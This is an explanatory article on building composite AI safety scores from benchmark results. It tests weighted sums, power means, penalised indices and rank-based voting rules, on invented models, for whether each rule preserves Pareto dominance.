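# Composite AI Safety Scores and Pareto Dominance

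## What is a composite safety score, and what does it mean to preserve Pareto dominance?

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises how an artificial-intelligence model performs on several tests of safe behaviour, called benchmarks. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a fixed rule for marking the responses. One benchmark might give a model 400 harmful requests and record the percentage it refuses. Another might disguise such requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and record the percentage of attempts that succeed. These percentages are the benchmark scores. Comparing thirty models on a dozen benchmarks involves 360 scores, so a single ranking is convenient.

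Statisticians have long ranked countries in the same way. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most of it also applies to AI models. A *composite index* is one number calculated from several *components*, each of which is a benchmark score or a graded domain. The OECD says such an index is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that it may disguise serious failings in some dimensions. This warning matters more for safety than for, say, industrial competitiveness, because one serious failing may be what the testers were looking for.

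### Building the index

The OECD divides the work of building a composite indicator into ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. The steps include filling in missing data and testing robustness. Five decisions determine the score: which components to use, whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the score, how to put them on a common scale, how to weight them, and how to combine them. An invented example with three models illustrates all five.

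| Model | Refuses harmful requests (%) | Resists jailbreaks (%) | Answers truthfully (%) | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
| C | 60 | 96 | 75 | 77 |

The OECD advises choosing components based on what is desirable to measure rather than what is available, though this advice is hard to follow. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of redundancy among benchmarks, examined a six-benchmark average over 4,576 language models and found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

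Jailbreak benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, where lower is better. The table shows 100 minus this rate so that higher is better in every column. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time against A and B and 4% of the time against C, so their scores are 70, 70 and 96.

The columns also share a unit, but scores on real benchmarks often aren't comparable even when they appear to use the same unit. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading models cluster between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, a capability test made up of hard science questions, and near 0.95 on HellaSwag, a capability test of everyday inference. A raw average of the two is therefore affected by differences in the tests' difficulty and spread of scores. *Normalisation* puts components on a common scale. The min-max method subtracts the lowest score in the column and divides by the distance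 from lowest to highest, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the invented table, it changes the three averages to 0.67 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.43 for C. The order stays the same, but C's lead over B grows from one point out of 100 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Weights set how much each component counts. The OECD calls them value judgements regardless of the method used to produce them, and points out that equal weighting is itself a choice of weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of AI agents that act in the physical world, computes its overall score as a weighted sum of four component scores, each with a default weight of 0.25. Those four scores rest on eighteen metrics with weights of their own, so even this modest index has 22 adjustable weights. The paper defends equal weights on the grounds that they favour no dimension in advance.

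What remains is to combine the components. The usual rule multiplies each normalised score by its weight and adds up:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with weights that sum to 1.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average, which *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most common method. The review also notes that the average assumes a surplus on one component can fully offset a deficit on another, a property known as *compensation*. Model C refuses only 60% of harmful requests but still scores higher than B because its resistance to jailbreaks makes up the difference.

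### Dominance

Model A scores at least as high as model B on all three components (90 against 85, 70 against 70, and 80 against 73) and higher on two. Economists say that A *Pareto-dominates* B, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In general, A dominates B if Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every component i and Aᵢ > Bᵢ for at least one, where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' scores on component i.

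Two models form a *comparable pair* if one dominates the other. Of the three pairs in the table, only A and B are comparable. A and C are not, because A leads on refusal and truthfulness while C leads on jailbreaks. A model is *non-dominated* if no other model in the set dominates it. In the table, A and C are non-dominated.

A model can earn the label while ranking poorly overall, because coming first on a single component, without a tie, is enough. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which measures how models affect their users, GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom of the pooled comparison on positive metrics but scored highest on the positive metrics from one constituent benchmark, the Creativity Support Index. Unless another model tied with it there, no model in the set dominates it. A model can also lead an index without dominating many rivals. The model with the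 highest average in *BenchScope* placed 441st on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, so it cannot dominate any of the 440 models above it on that test.

An index is *dominance-preserving* if it always gives a dominating model a strictly higher score than the model it dominates. It is *weakly* dominance-preserving if it may also tie the two but never reverses them. A dominates B, and the equal-weight average correctly scores A four points higher. A cautious evaluator might instead score each model by its worst component, which gives both A and B 70. This index is only weakly dominance-preserving, because the tie ignores A's better refusals and more truthful answers.

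### Why this is a minimal demand

Preserving Pareto dominance requires only that A score above B, and places no constraint on how C ranks against either. Anyone who accepts that the three components are good things to have must agree that A ranks above B, however they would weight them. This is useful because the weights are the main thing in dispute in this field. The OECD reports a disagreement between "aggregators", who think a single summary figure is meaningful and good for attracting attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at the separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. That objection applies to a claim that C is safer than B, but not to the claim that A is safer than B on these tests, because every set of positive weights puts A above B.

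An index that doesn't preserve Pareto dominance can lower a model's score when the model improves. If an evaluator forgets to reverse the jailbreak column and averages in the raw attack success rate, B scores (85 + 30 + 73) / 3 = 62.7. If B's developer then halves the attack success rate to 15% and changes nothing else, the correct average rises from 76 to 81, but the faulty one falls to 57.7. A developer trying to raise the faulty average would therefore have a reason not to fix the weakness.

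Even a carefully designed index can fail to preserve Pareto dominance. Jain's index measures how evenly users share a resource. It is the square of the sum of the scores, divided by the number of scores times the sum of their squares, and it equals 1 when all the scores are the same. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007), a mathematical paper on indices and Pareto optimality, gives it as an example of an index that is not monotone, meaning that raising a score can lower the index. On the invented table, B gets 0.993 and A gets 0.990. B is more even only because it is worse at the things A does best, so someone who values an even profile still has reason to be wary of such a measure.

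The same paper proves two short theorems about dominance preservation and the top-scoring model. First, if an index is strictly dominance-preserving, no model in the set can dominate the top-scoring one, because a dominating model would have scored higher. Conversely, if the top-scoring model is non-dominated in every possible set, the index must be at least weakly dominance-preserving. Otherwise, it would score some model above another that dominates it, and in a set of just those two, the top-scoring model would be dominated.

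An older argument for preserving Pareto dominance comes from voting theory, with components as the voters and models as the candidates. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The OECD concludes that we must accept a rule that meets fewer of them. One of the few conditions it keeps is monotonicity, which requires that greater support for a candidate not harm its chances. Preserving Pareto dominance applies the same idea to composite scores.

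### What dominance takes for granted

A dominating model can reasonably be called safer only if every component is correctly oriented, measured for every model, and accurate enough to rank the models meaningfully.

It can be hard to decide which direction of a measure counts as better. The OECD's example is the international mobility of researchers, which a country worried about brain drain wants to minimise and a group of countries keen to learn from one another wants to maximise. In AI safety, the difficult case is refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a composite of three refusal benchmarks, one of which, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Reversing the direction of one score made the composite easier to recover from a small number of test items, and helped more than replacing random sampling of the items.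 For some quantities, neither direction is right. The best rate at which an agent asks for confirmation before acting lies somewhere between never, which is reckless, and always, which makes the agent useless. An evaluator would have to score how close the agent comes to that rate before "higher is better" could apply.

Complete measurement is a demanding condition, since one missing score leaves dominance undefined for a pair of models. Suppose that nobody ran the refusal benchmark on A. Its two remaining scores average 75, so B, with its 76, moves ahead of a model that is at least as good on everything. This happens because the weights have changed, and refusal now counts for a third of B's score and none of A's. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which proposes a method for comparing models on incomplete results, addresses this effect of missing observations on each model's weights. Evaluators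 can instead fill the gap with an estimate. The OECD quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called that practice "both seductive and dangerous", and adds that no statistical test can show whether values are missing because of what they would have been. There is reason to suspect this with safety scores, because a developer may be slower to publish a bad result than a good one.

Dominance also depends on how accurate the scores are. On a benchmark of 400 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the sampling of questions alone. A's 7-point lead over B in truthfulness would probably persist on a new set of questions, but their tie on jailbreaks probably would not. If the two models are equally resistant, new prompts will put B slightly ahead about half the time, and A will then no longer dominate B, even though neither model has changed. Such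 a small change barely affects an average, but a reversal on even one component ends dominance. According to the British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, a dominated option cannot be the best one available, provided the scores are accurate.

Even where all three assumptions hold, whether one option dominates another depends on which components are included. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, gives an example with six options for a crisis response centre, two of which are dominated. It advises against removing those two, because cost is not among the criteria and a dominated option may be cheap. The same problem arises in AI safety when a table has only refusal and jailbreak columns. A model that refused every request would score 100 on both and dominate any model with a lower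 score on either. It would also be useless, but the table would not show this without a column for over-refusal.

Current headline scores include averages of benchmark results, as in HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index; averaged grades from expert reviewers, as in the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies; and latent-ability scores, in which a statistical model estimates an unobserved trait along with the difficulty of each test, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algebra can show which of the underlying rules preserve dominance, but only under assumptions that must be checked against the published data. If the data don't meet those assumptions, a rule that preserves dominance in theory may not do so in practice. And if dominance is as rare among models as *Multi-criteria analysis* reports it to be among policy options, the weights determine most of the ranking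 even when the rule always preserves dominance.

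## Which ways of combining scores preserve dominance?

An index preserves dominance exactly when it is strictly increasing in every component, meaning that raising any one score while holding the others fixed always raises the index. The formula alone is enough to check this.

An index must be strictly increasing in every component to preserve dominance. If it is not, then for some set of scores, raising one component leaves the index unchanged or lowers it. A model with the higher score on that component dominates a model with the lower score and the same scores on everything else, but the index does not rank it higher.

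Strict increase is also sufficient to preserve dominance. If A dominates B, we can replace B's scores with A's one at a time. Each replacement leaves the index unchanged where the models tie and raises it where A leads. A leads on at least one score, so A's index is higher than B's. For the invented models of the previous section, the scores go from B's (85, 70, 73) to (90, 70, 73) and then to A's (90, 70, 80), and the equal-weight average rises from 76 to 77.7 to 80.

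The same argument shows which indices are weakly dominance-preserving if "always rises" is replaced with "never falls". Some familiar averages fail even this test. *Weakly monotone averaging functions* (Wilkin and Beliakov, 2014) gives the example of the mode, the most frequent value. Suppose seven reviewers grade a model 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and its overall grade is the mode, 3. If the two reviewers who gave 1s raise their grades to 2, the overall grade drops to 2.

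### Weighted sums

A weighted sum preserves dominance if every weight is positive, however large or small the weights are, because one more point on component i adds wᵢ to the index.

A zero weight makes the index only weakly dominance-preserving, because two models that differ only on the ignored component get the same score. Standard definitions allow zero weights. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019), for instance, requires only that no weight be negative. A benchmark that appears in the results table but not in the headline score has a weight of zero, even though few evaluators would deliberately run a benchmark and give it no weight.

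A negative weight can reverse the order of a comparable pair. With weights of 0.5 on refusal, 1 on jailbreak resistance and −0.5 on truthfulness, which still sum to 1, A scores 45 + 70 − 40 = 75 and B scores 42.5 + 70 − 36.5 = 76. B scores higher because it is less truthful. Statistical methods that derive weights from the data can produce such weights, even though nobody would choose them on purpose.

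### Power means

Most of the alternatives to the weighted sum belong to one family, the power means. With weights that sum to 1, the power mean of order p is

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the power mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The power mean approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity and the highest as p rises towards infinity. With equal weights, the three invented models score as follows:

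| Order p | Name | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 90 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 79.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 79.2 | 75.5 | 74.2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The power mean increases with xᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(Mₚ/xᵢ)^(1−p). This rate is positive whenever the weights and scores are positive and p is finite, so the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all preserve dominance on positive scores. Choosing a different one of these means can change the order of a pair only if neither member dominates the other. C scores higher than B on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric and harmonic means, because a lower p gives more influence to C's weak refusal score. A scores higher than B at every finite p.

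### What a zero does

When p is zero or negative, a single score of zero makes the power mean zero. For example, a model with scores of (0, 96, 75) dominates one with scores of (0, 20, 20), but both have a geometric mean of 0. The geometric and harmonic means therefore preserve dominance only weakly when scores can be zero.

Evaluators often choose these means because of this behaviour. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, because an arithmetic mean lets a high value on one mask a low value on the other. It first subtracts the over-refusal rate from 100 to get a compliance rate, since the harmonic mean only makes sense if higher is better for both scores. A model that refuses everything then scores 0, which seems right, but so does a worse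 model that refuses every harmless request and only 80% of the harmful ones.

Zeros are also easy to get. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark for detecting procedural errors by conversational agents, takes a weighted geometric mean of four terms. Two of the terms equal 1 minus the ratio of the system's error to a trivial baseline's error. A system that only matches one of those baselines gets 0 on that term, and so 0 overall, however good its other three terms are. Min-max scaling always creates zeros, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, because it gives the worst model on each component a 0. Each of the three invented models is last or joint last on at least one component, so min-max scaling followed by a geometric mean would give all of them 0.

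The usual fix is to replace zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, did this with scores from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which rates progress towards artificial general intelligence as an equally weighted average over ten cognitive domains. On that average, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27 and GPT-5 scores 58. GPT-4 scores zero in four domains and GPT-5 in one, long-term memory storage. After replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁶, Fourati reports a geometric mean of 0 for GPT-4 and 16 for GPT-5, and a harmonic mean of 0 for both.

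The floor restores strict dominance preservation in principle, except when models differ only in scores below it, but the resulting scores depend heavily on its arbitrary value. GPT-5 has one zero among ten domains, so a floor a hundred times smaller would multiply its geometric mean by 100^(−1/10), or about 0.63, lowering it from 16 to about 10. Fourati's own proposal works better. It averages the power mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. In the half of that range where p is positive, a zero on one domain does not make the whole mean zero, so this average separates models that the harmonic mean ties.

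### The worst, best and middle scores

The minimum is only weakly dominance-preserving, as its tie between A and B showed, and so are the maximum and the median. None of them falls when a component rises, but they often stay the same. Raising A's refusal rate from 90 to 99 would leave its median at 80, and raising its truthfulness from 80 to 89 would leave its maximum at 90. Fourati objects to the minimum on practical grounds, because it changes only when the weakest component improves and so does not reflect most progress.

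Unlike the minimum, the median doesn't even show a model's worst result. A model with scores of 90, 80 and 5 has a median of 80, which would stay the same if the 5 fell to 0.

An evaluator who wants to emphasise the worst score can avoid the ties by averaging the minimum with the arithmetic mean. This preserves dominance because adding a strictly increasing index to one that never falls as scores rise gives a strictly increasing index. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call this combination the "co-limitation proxy" and include it among the thirteen methods they compare. It gives A 75, B 73 and C 68.5, so A stays ahead of B, and C still drops to last place because of its refusal score.

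### Distance to an ideal point

Some indices measure how far a model is from an ideal set of scores. The best known is TOPSIS, which Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, use as their starting point. It takes the best observed value on each component as the ideal and the worst as the anti-ideal, and scores each option by

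closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the distance to the ideal and d⁻ the distance to the anti-ideal. Raising a component brings the option nearer to the ideal and takes it further from the anti-ideal, and both changes increase the closeness. With ordinary straight-line distance the method therefore preserves dominance within a given set. On the raw invented scores, the ideal is (90, 96, 80) and the anti-ideal (60, 70, 73), and the results are 0.54 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.46 for C.

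There are two ways to lose this property. One is to measure distance by the largest single gap, as Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero do to rule out compensation. A and B both have their largest gap on jailbreaks, where each is 26 points short of the ideal, so their distances tie. The other is to set an ideal that a model can overshoot. If an evaluator decided that the ideal refusal rate was 85%, A's 90% would count as a 5-point error, and an otherwise identical model with 85% would beat it. That may be the right result if the evaluator believes that 85% is best, but then refusal no longer meets dominance's assumption that higher is better.

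### Weights chosen in each model's favour

The benefit-of-the-doubt method avoids disputes over weights by giving each model its own. For each model, it finds the non-negative weights that maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, provided no model in the set would score above 1 with those weights. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018), in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, explain that the method is appealing for ranking countries because each country may have spent its resources on different goals, and its weights reflect that choice.

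The method is weakly dominance-preserving. If A dominates B, then A scores at least as high as B under the weights that maximise B's score, and switching to the weights that maximise A's score can't lower it. But ties are common. A and C both score 1 on the invented table because each is the best on some measure, which can be given all the weight. B scores 0.97, with no weight on truthfulness. If B had matched A's 90 on refusal, it would also have scored 1, despite being less truthful than A and no better on any other measure. Greco and colleagues note that, without further constraints, most of the units in an application may end up with the top score.

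Weights of zero are also common in practice. *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2024) applied the method to the health, education and income scores of 189 countries, and income received a weight of zero for at least three quarters of them. In a safety index, this would be like ignoring a model's resistance to jailbreaks because it was poor. The usual solution is to restrict the weights, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues set a minimum of 0.05 for each. Any positive minimum on every component also makes the method strictly dominance-preserving, because A then gains something from every component on which it leads.

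### Penalising imbalance

The rules so far either preserve dominance or fail in ways that are easy to spot. The Mazziotta–Pareto index, which the Italian national statistical institute has used, is harder to judge by eye. It starts with the arithmetic mean M of a unit's scores and subtracts a penalty for unevenness:

MPI = M − S²/M,

where S² is the variance of the scores, calculated by dividing by n. On a scale of 0 to 100, a model with scores of (20, 20, 60) has a mean of 33.3 and a variance of 355.6, so its index is 33.3 − 10.7 = 22.7. If the last score rises to 90, the mean rises to 43.3 but the variance rises to 1,088.9, and the index falls to 43.3 − 25.1 = 18.2. The improved model dominates the original and scores lower. It even scores lower than a model with 20 on all three components, whose index is 20.

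A little algebra shows when this happens. Let Q be the mean of the squared scores. The variance is Q − M², so the index equals 2M − Q/M. Raising one component x by a small amount changes M at a rate of 1/n and Q at a rate of 2x/n, and so changes the index at a rate of

(1/n) × (2 − 2x/M + Q/M²).

Q/M² is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation, cv², where cv is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The rate is therefore negative when

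x/M > 1.5 + cv²/2.

The index falls when a component score that is already more than about one and a half times the model's own mean rises further. For example, when the other two scores are 20, each increase in the third score beyond 44.9 lowers the index.

Larger improvements can break dominance only when there are at least three components. With two scores x and y, 2M − Q/M simplifies to 2xy/(x + y), their harmonic mean, so the index preserves dominance on positive scores and has the harmonic mean's usual problem with zeros.

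Whether the index preserves dominance also depends on the scale. Statisticians normally convert the components to a scale of roughly 70 to 130 before calculating this index, and on that scale a score can hardly reach one and a half times the mean. If all scores lie within those limits, raising a component can lower the index only when there are at least five components. Even then, the reversals are small and occur in extreme profiles. With five components, four of them at 70, the index starts to fall only when the fifth passes 124, and at 130 it is just 0.05 points below its peak. With ten components, nine of them at 70, the index starts to fall when the tenth passes about 112, and it can drop by up to 0.3 points.

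Applying the formula directly to percentages would give less protection against reversals, though uneven scores alone are not enough to cause one. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, tested twelve language models on plain harmful prompts and on the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and also recorded how often the replies to the templates were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. Subtracting each of these failure rates from 100 gives three components. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, has the most uneven profile, with 88.2, 29.2 and 68.9. Its best score is 1.42 times its mean, and raising that score would start to lower the index only above 1.58 times the mean. A reversal is more likely on hard benchmarks, where a model may score near zero on most components and well on one.

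Mariani and colleagues generalise the index by applying a similar penalty to other power means, and prove that the resulting indices are "weakly monotone". Wilkin and Beliakov use this term for an index that does not fall when *every* component rises by the same amount. Such an index can still fall when only one component rises, so weak monotonicity does not make an index even weakly dominance-preserving. The penalised geometric mean, which Mariani and colleagues found best at reducing differences between rankings, multiplies the geometric mean by e to the power of minus the variance of the scores' logarithms. It can reverse dominance with only two components, since (20, 60) scores 25.6 and (20, 90) scores 24.1.

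The argument for penalising imbalance is that some things cannot make up for the lack of others. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare wellbeing to a crop whose growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest, and would treat a balanced profile as better than an uneven one with the same average. A similar argument can be made for safety, since an attacker will look for the weakest point. This is a reason to prefer (50, 50) to (20, 80), but the geometric mean already does that, scoring them 50 and 40, and it never lowers a model's score for improving. The argument does not justify a penalty that ranks (20, 20, 60) above (20, 20, 90) unless the extra 30 points do some harm, because the weakest points are identical.

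The table gives the verdict on each rule, assuming that higher is better on every component and that no score is negative.

| Rule | Preserves dominance? | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights positive | Yes | None |
| Weighted sum, some weights zero | Weakly | Ties models that differ only on ignored components |
| Weighted sum, any weight negative | No | A gain on that component lowers the index |
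| Power mean, p above 0 and finite | Yes | All weights positive |
| Geometric and harmonic means | Yes, on positive scores | Only weakly if a score can be zero |
| Minimum, maximum, median | Weakly | Most changes do not affect them |
| Average of minimum and arithmetic mean | Yes | None |
| Straight-line distance to an ideal point | Yes | No score may overshoot the ideal |
| Largest gap from an ideal point | Weakly | Ignores all smaller gaps |
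| Benefit of the doubt | Weakly | Strictly if every weight has a positive minimum |
| Mazziotta–Pareto index | No, with three or more components | Reversals are rare on the 70 to 130 scale |

### Compensation and the meaning of weights

Several very different rules pass the test. They differ in how much compensation they allow, but all allow some. If an index is continuous and strictly increasing, a gain on one component must outweigh a sufficiently small loss on another. An index that allows no compensation, such as the minimum, must therefore either give equal scores to some pairs in which one dominates the other or be discontinuous.

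Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, measure compensation by a substitution rate: the number of points a unit must gain on component r to offset the loss of one point on component j. In a weighted sum, losing a point on j costs wⱼ and gaining a point on r brings wᵣ, so the rate is wⱼ/wᵣ whatever the scores are. In a power mean it is

(wⱼ/wᵣ) × (xᵣ/xⱼ)^(1−p),

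which depends on where the model stands. Model C refuses 60% of harmful requests and resists 96% of jailbreaks. With equal weights, offsetting one lost point of refusal takes 1 point of jailbreak resistance under the arithmetic mean, about 1.6 under the geometric mean and about 2.6 under the harmonic mean. Greco and colleagues report that the United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 to answer the criticism that the old formula let countries substitute one dimension perfectly for another. They call the change only a partial solution, because the geometric mean still allows trade-offs.

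The weights in a weighted sum are therefore rates of exchange. Most people set them to reflect how important each component is, a practice Munda and Nardo argue is indefensible. An exchange rate depends on the units the components are measured in, whereas importance does not. Their example is a sustainability index in which a 1-point fall in the percentage of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income. If the statisticians switch to income per head, the same judgement might become 100 euros, and the weights have to change even though nobody's priorities have changed. Normalisation does not remove the problem. After min-max scaling of the invented table, equal weights make one point of truthfulness count as much as 4.3 points of refusal, because the models' truthfulness scores span 7 points and their refusal scores span 30.

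Munda and Nardo recommend deriving weights for a linear index from judgements of indifference. Suppose an evaluator would be indifferent to a fall in refusal from 90 to 80 if jailbreak resistance rose from 70 to 90. Then 10 points of refusal are worth 20 of jailbreak resistance, so refusal should have twice the weight of jailbreak resistance. If they would also be indifferent to losing 5 points of truthfulness for a gain of 10 in jailbreak resistance, truthfulness should have the same weight as refusal. Since the weights must sum to 1, they are 0.4 for refusal, 0.2 for jailbreak resistance and 0.4 for truthfulness. With n components, this takes n − 1 such judgements.

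The method is hard to apply because the evaluator has to think about specific amounts. Munda and Nardo add that it requires scores without any uncertainty, which few benchmarks provide. They conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance should replace compensatory formulas with rules based on pairwise comparisons, though this may lose information about how large the differences are.

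### When an additive index is justified

Even carefully chosen exchange rates make sense only if they do not depend on the other components. Decision theorists call the underlying condition *preferential independence*. A group of components meets it if the evaluator's preferences among scores on that group do not depend on the fixed scores of the rest. In the theory associated with Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, an additive index can represent the evaluator's preferences over three or more components only if every group meets this condition. Given some technical assumptions, the condition is also sufficient.

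Safety benchmarks can easily violate preferential independence. Suppose two models both refuse 90% of plainly worded harmful requests. The first resists 70% of jailbreaks and answers truthfully 80% of the time, while the second resists 96% and answers truthfully 75% of the time. Many evaluators would choose the second. Now suppose both models refuse only 5% of plain requests. An attacker hardly needs a jailbreak, so the second model's greater resistance to jailbreaks matters much less, and the same evaluators might reasonably choose the more truthful model. Their preference between jailbreak resistance and truthfulness depends on refusal, and no weighted sum can represent that. Greco and colleagues call preferential independence a very strong assumption, and Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero say it is very difficult to satisfy in practice.

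Switching to a geometric mean does not avoid additivity, although its exchange rates vary. In this theory, a composite is additive if it ranks models in the same order as a sum of separate functions of each component. The geometric mean meets this definition because it ranks models in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of their component scores. Every power mean with finite p is also additive on positive scores, so its exchange rate between jailbreak resistance and truthfulness depends only on those two scores.

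Dominance requires much less than this. The evaluators in the example still prefer more jailbreak resistance to less at any level of refusal, even if the size of the benefit varies, so they should still want an index that preserves dominance. Dominance becomes doubtful only if the *direction* of a preference changes. For example, skill at following instructions may be an advantage in a model that refuses harmful requests but a danger in one that does not.

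Corrente and colleagues use the Choquet integral, an index that allows for such dependence. It assigns a weight to every set of components, including single components, and adding a component to a set can never reduce the set's weight. This condition makes the index weakly dominance-preserving, and strictly so if every addition increases the weight. A simple version with two components could be 0.25x + 0.25y + 0.5 min(x, y), where x is refusal of harmful requests and y is compliance with harmless ones. A model that refuses every request scores 25, as does one that refuses none, while a model with 80 on both components scores 80.

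The difficulty is the number of judgements involved. Even if only pairs of benchmarks interact, a dozen benchmarks need 12 individual weights and 66 weights for pairs. Corrente and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask experts for so many numbers directly and instead infer them from simpler comparisons, such as which of two countries is better or which of two criteria matters more.

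## Do rank-based indices preserve dominance, and what do they give up?

A rank-based index uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, so it doesn't require normalising scores or deciding how many points on one test are worth a point on another. Most rank-based rules used for AI models are old voting rules, and Zhang and Hardt (2024) analyse them in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating the benchmarks as voters.

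The average rank is the mean of a model's positions on the benchmarks, where 1 is best and tied models share the average of the positions they occupy. It orders models in the same way as the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each benchmark and half a point for each tie. Dividing a model's Borda points by its number of comparisons gives its mean win rate. Pairwise majority takes two models at a time, and A beats B if A scores higher than B on more benchmarks than B does than A. The invented models of the earlier sections come out as follows:

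| Model | Refusal rank | Jailbreak rank | Truthfulness rank | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Under pairwise majority, A beats B by two benchmarks to none, A beats C by two to one, and C beats B by two to one. Every rule gives the order A, C, B, as do the arithmetic means.

### Average rank preserves dominance if the scores are complete

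Suppose A dominates B and every model has a score on every benchmark. A and B share a rank on benchmarks where they tie, and A has a strictly better rank wherever it scores higher. Since A scores higher on at least one benchmark and lower on none, its average rank is strictly better than B's. The same argument works for mean win rate and for any positive weights on the benchmarks.

Average rank preserves dominance even though raising a model's score doesn't always improve its rank. The rule that an index preserves dominance only if raising any score raises the index applies when a model's index depends on its own scores alone, but a rank also depends on other models' scores. If B's truthfulness rose from 73 to 74.9, B would still be behind C and its average rank would stay at 2.5. Dominance would still hold, because an unimproved copy of B in the same table would rank below the new version.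 But a developer who improves a model without overtaking another gets no credit. Ranks also ignore the size of a lead, so C's 26-point lead on jailbreaks counts no more than a lead of a tenth of a point would.

The proof fails when evaluators rank models on different subsets of the benchmarks. Suppose they run the refusal benchmark on B and C only, and the other two benchmarks on A and C only. B comes first on refusal, so its average rank is 1. A comes second on jailbreaks and first on truthfulness, for an average of 1.5, and C averages 1.67. B now has the best average rank, although A dominates it on the full scores, because B was ranked only against C, on the test where C is weakest. Missing scores also distort averages of raw scores, but ranks have the further problem that they mean little unless we know which other models took the test. Missing results for other models don't undermine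 the comparison of A with B, because the proof needs only that A and B have results on the same benchmarks and differ on at least one of them.

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio et al., 2025) proposes a rank-based method for incomplete data. The method pools individual test questions from many benchmarks and fits a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each AI model a positive strength and sets its probability of coming first in a group equal to its share of the group's total strength. A win over a strong model then counts for more than a win over a weak one. The resulting rankings stayed close to those of the original leaderboards even with 95% of the measurements missing. In the example above, the method would still rank B above its rivals, because B has never lost and the best-fitting strength for an unbeaten model is infinite. Its rankings can also contradict the pairwise majorities.

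### How majority contests can crown a dominated model

Pairwise majority preserves dominance between any two models, because every benchmark that separates them favours the dominating one. The trouble starts when an evaluator chains the contests together. Take four models and three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | b | a |
| 2 | a | x | y | b |
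| 3 | b | a | x | y |

The evaluator first compares x with a, then the winner with b, and then that winner with y. Model a beats x on benchmarks 2 and 3, b beats a on benchmarks 1 and 3, and y beats b on benchmarks 1 and 2. Model y wins overall, although x is ahead of y on all three benchmarks, because the evaluator never compared the two. Changing the order of comparisons can make any of the four models win.

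An organisation could easily do this by accident. Suppose it starts with x as its approved model and switches whenever a new release does better on most of its safety benchmarks. If a, b and y are released in that order, it will switch three times and end up with a model that is worse than x on every benchmark.

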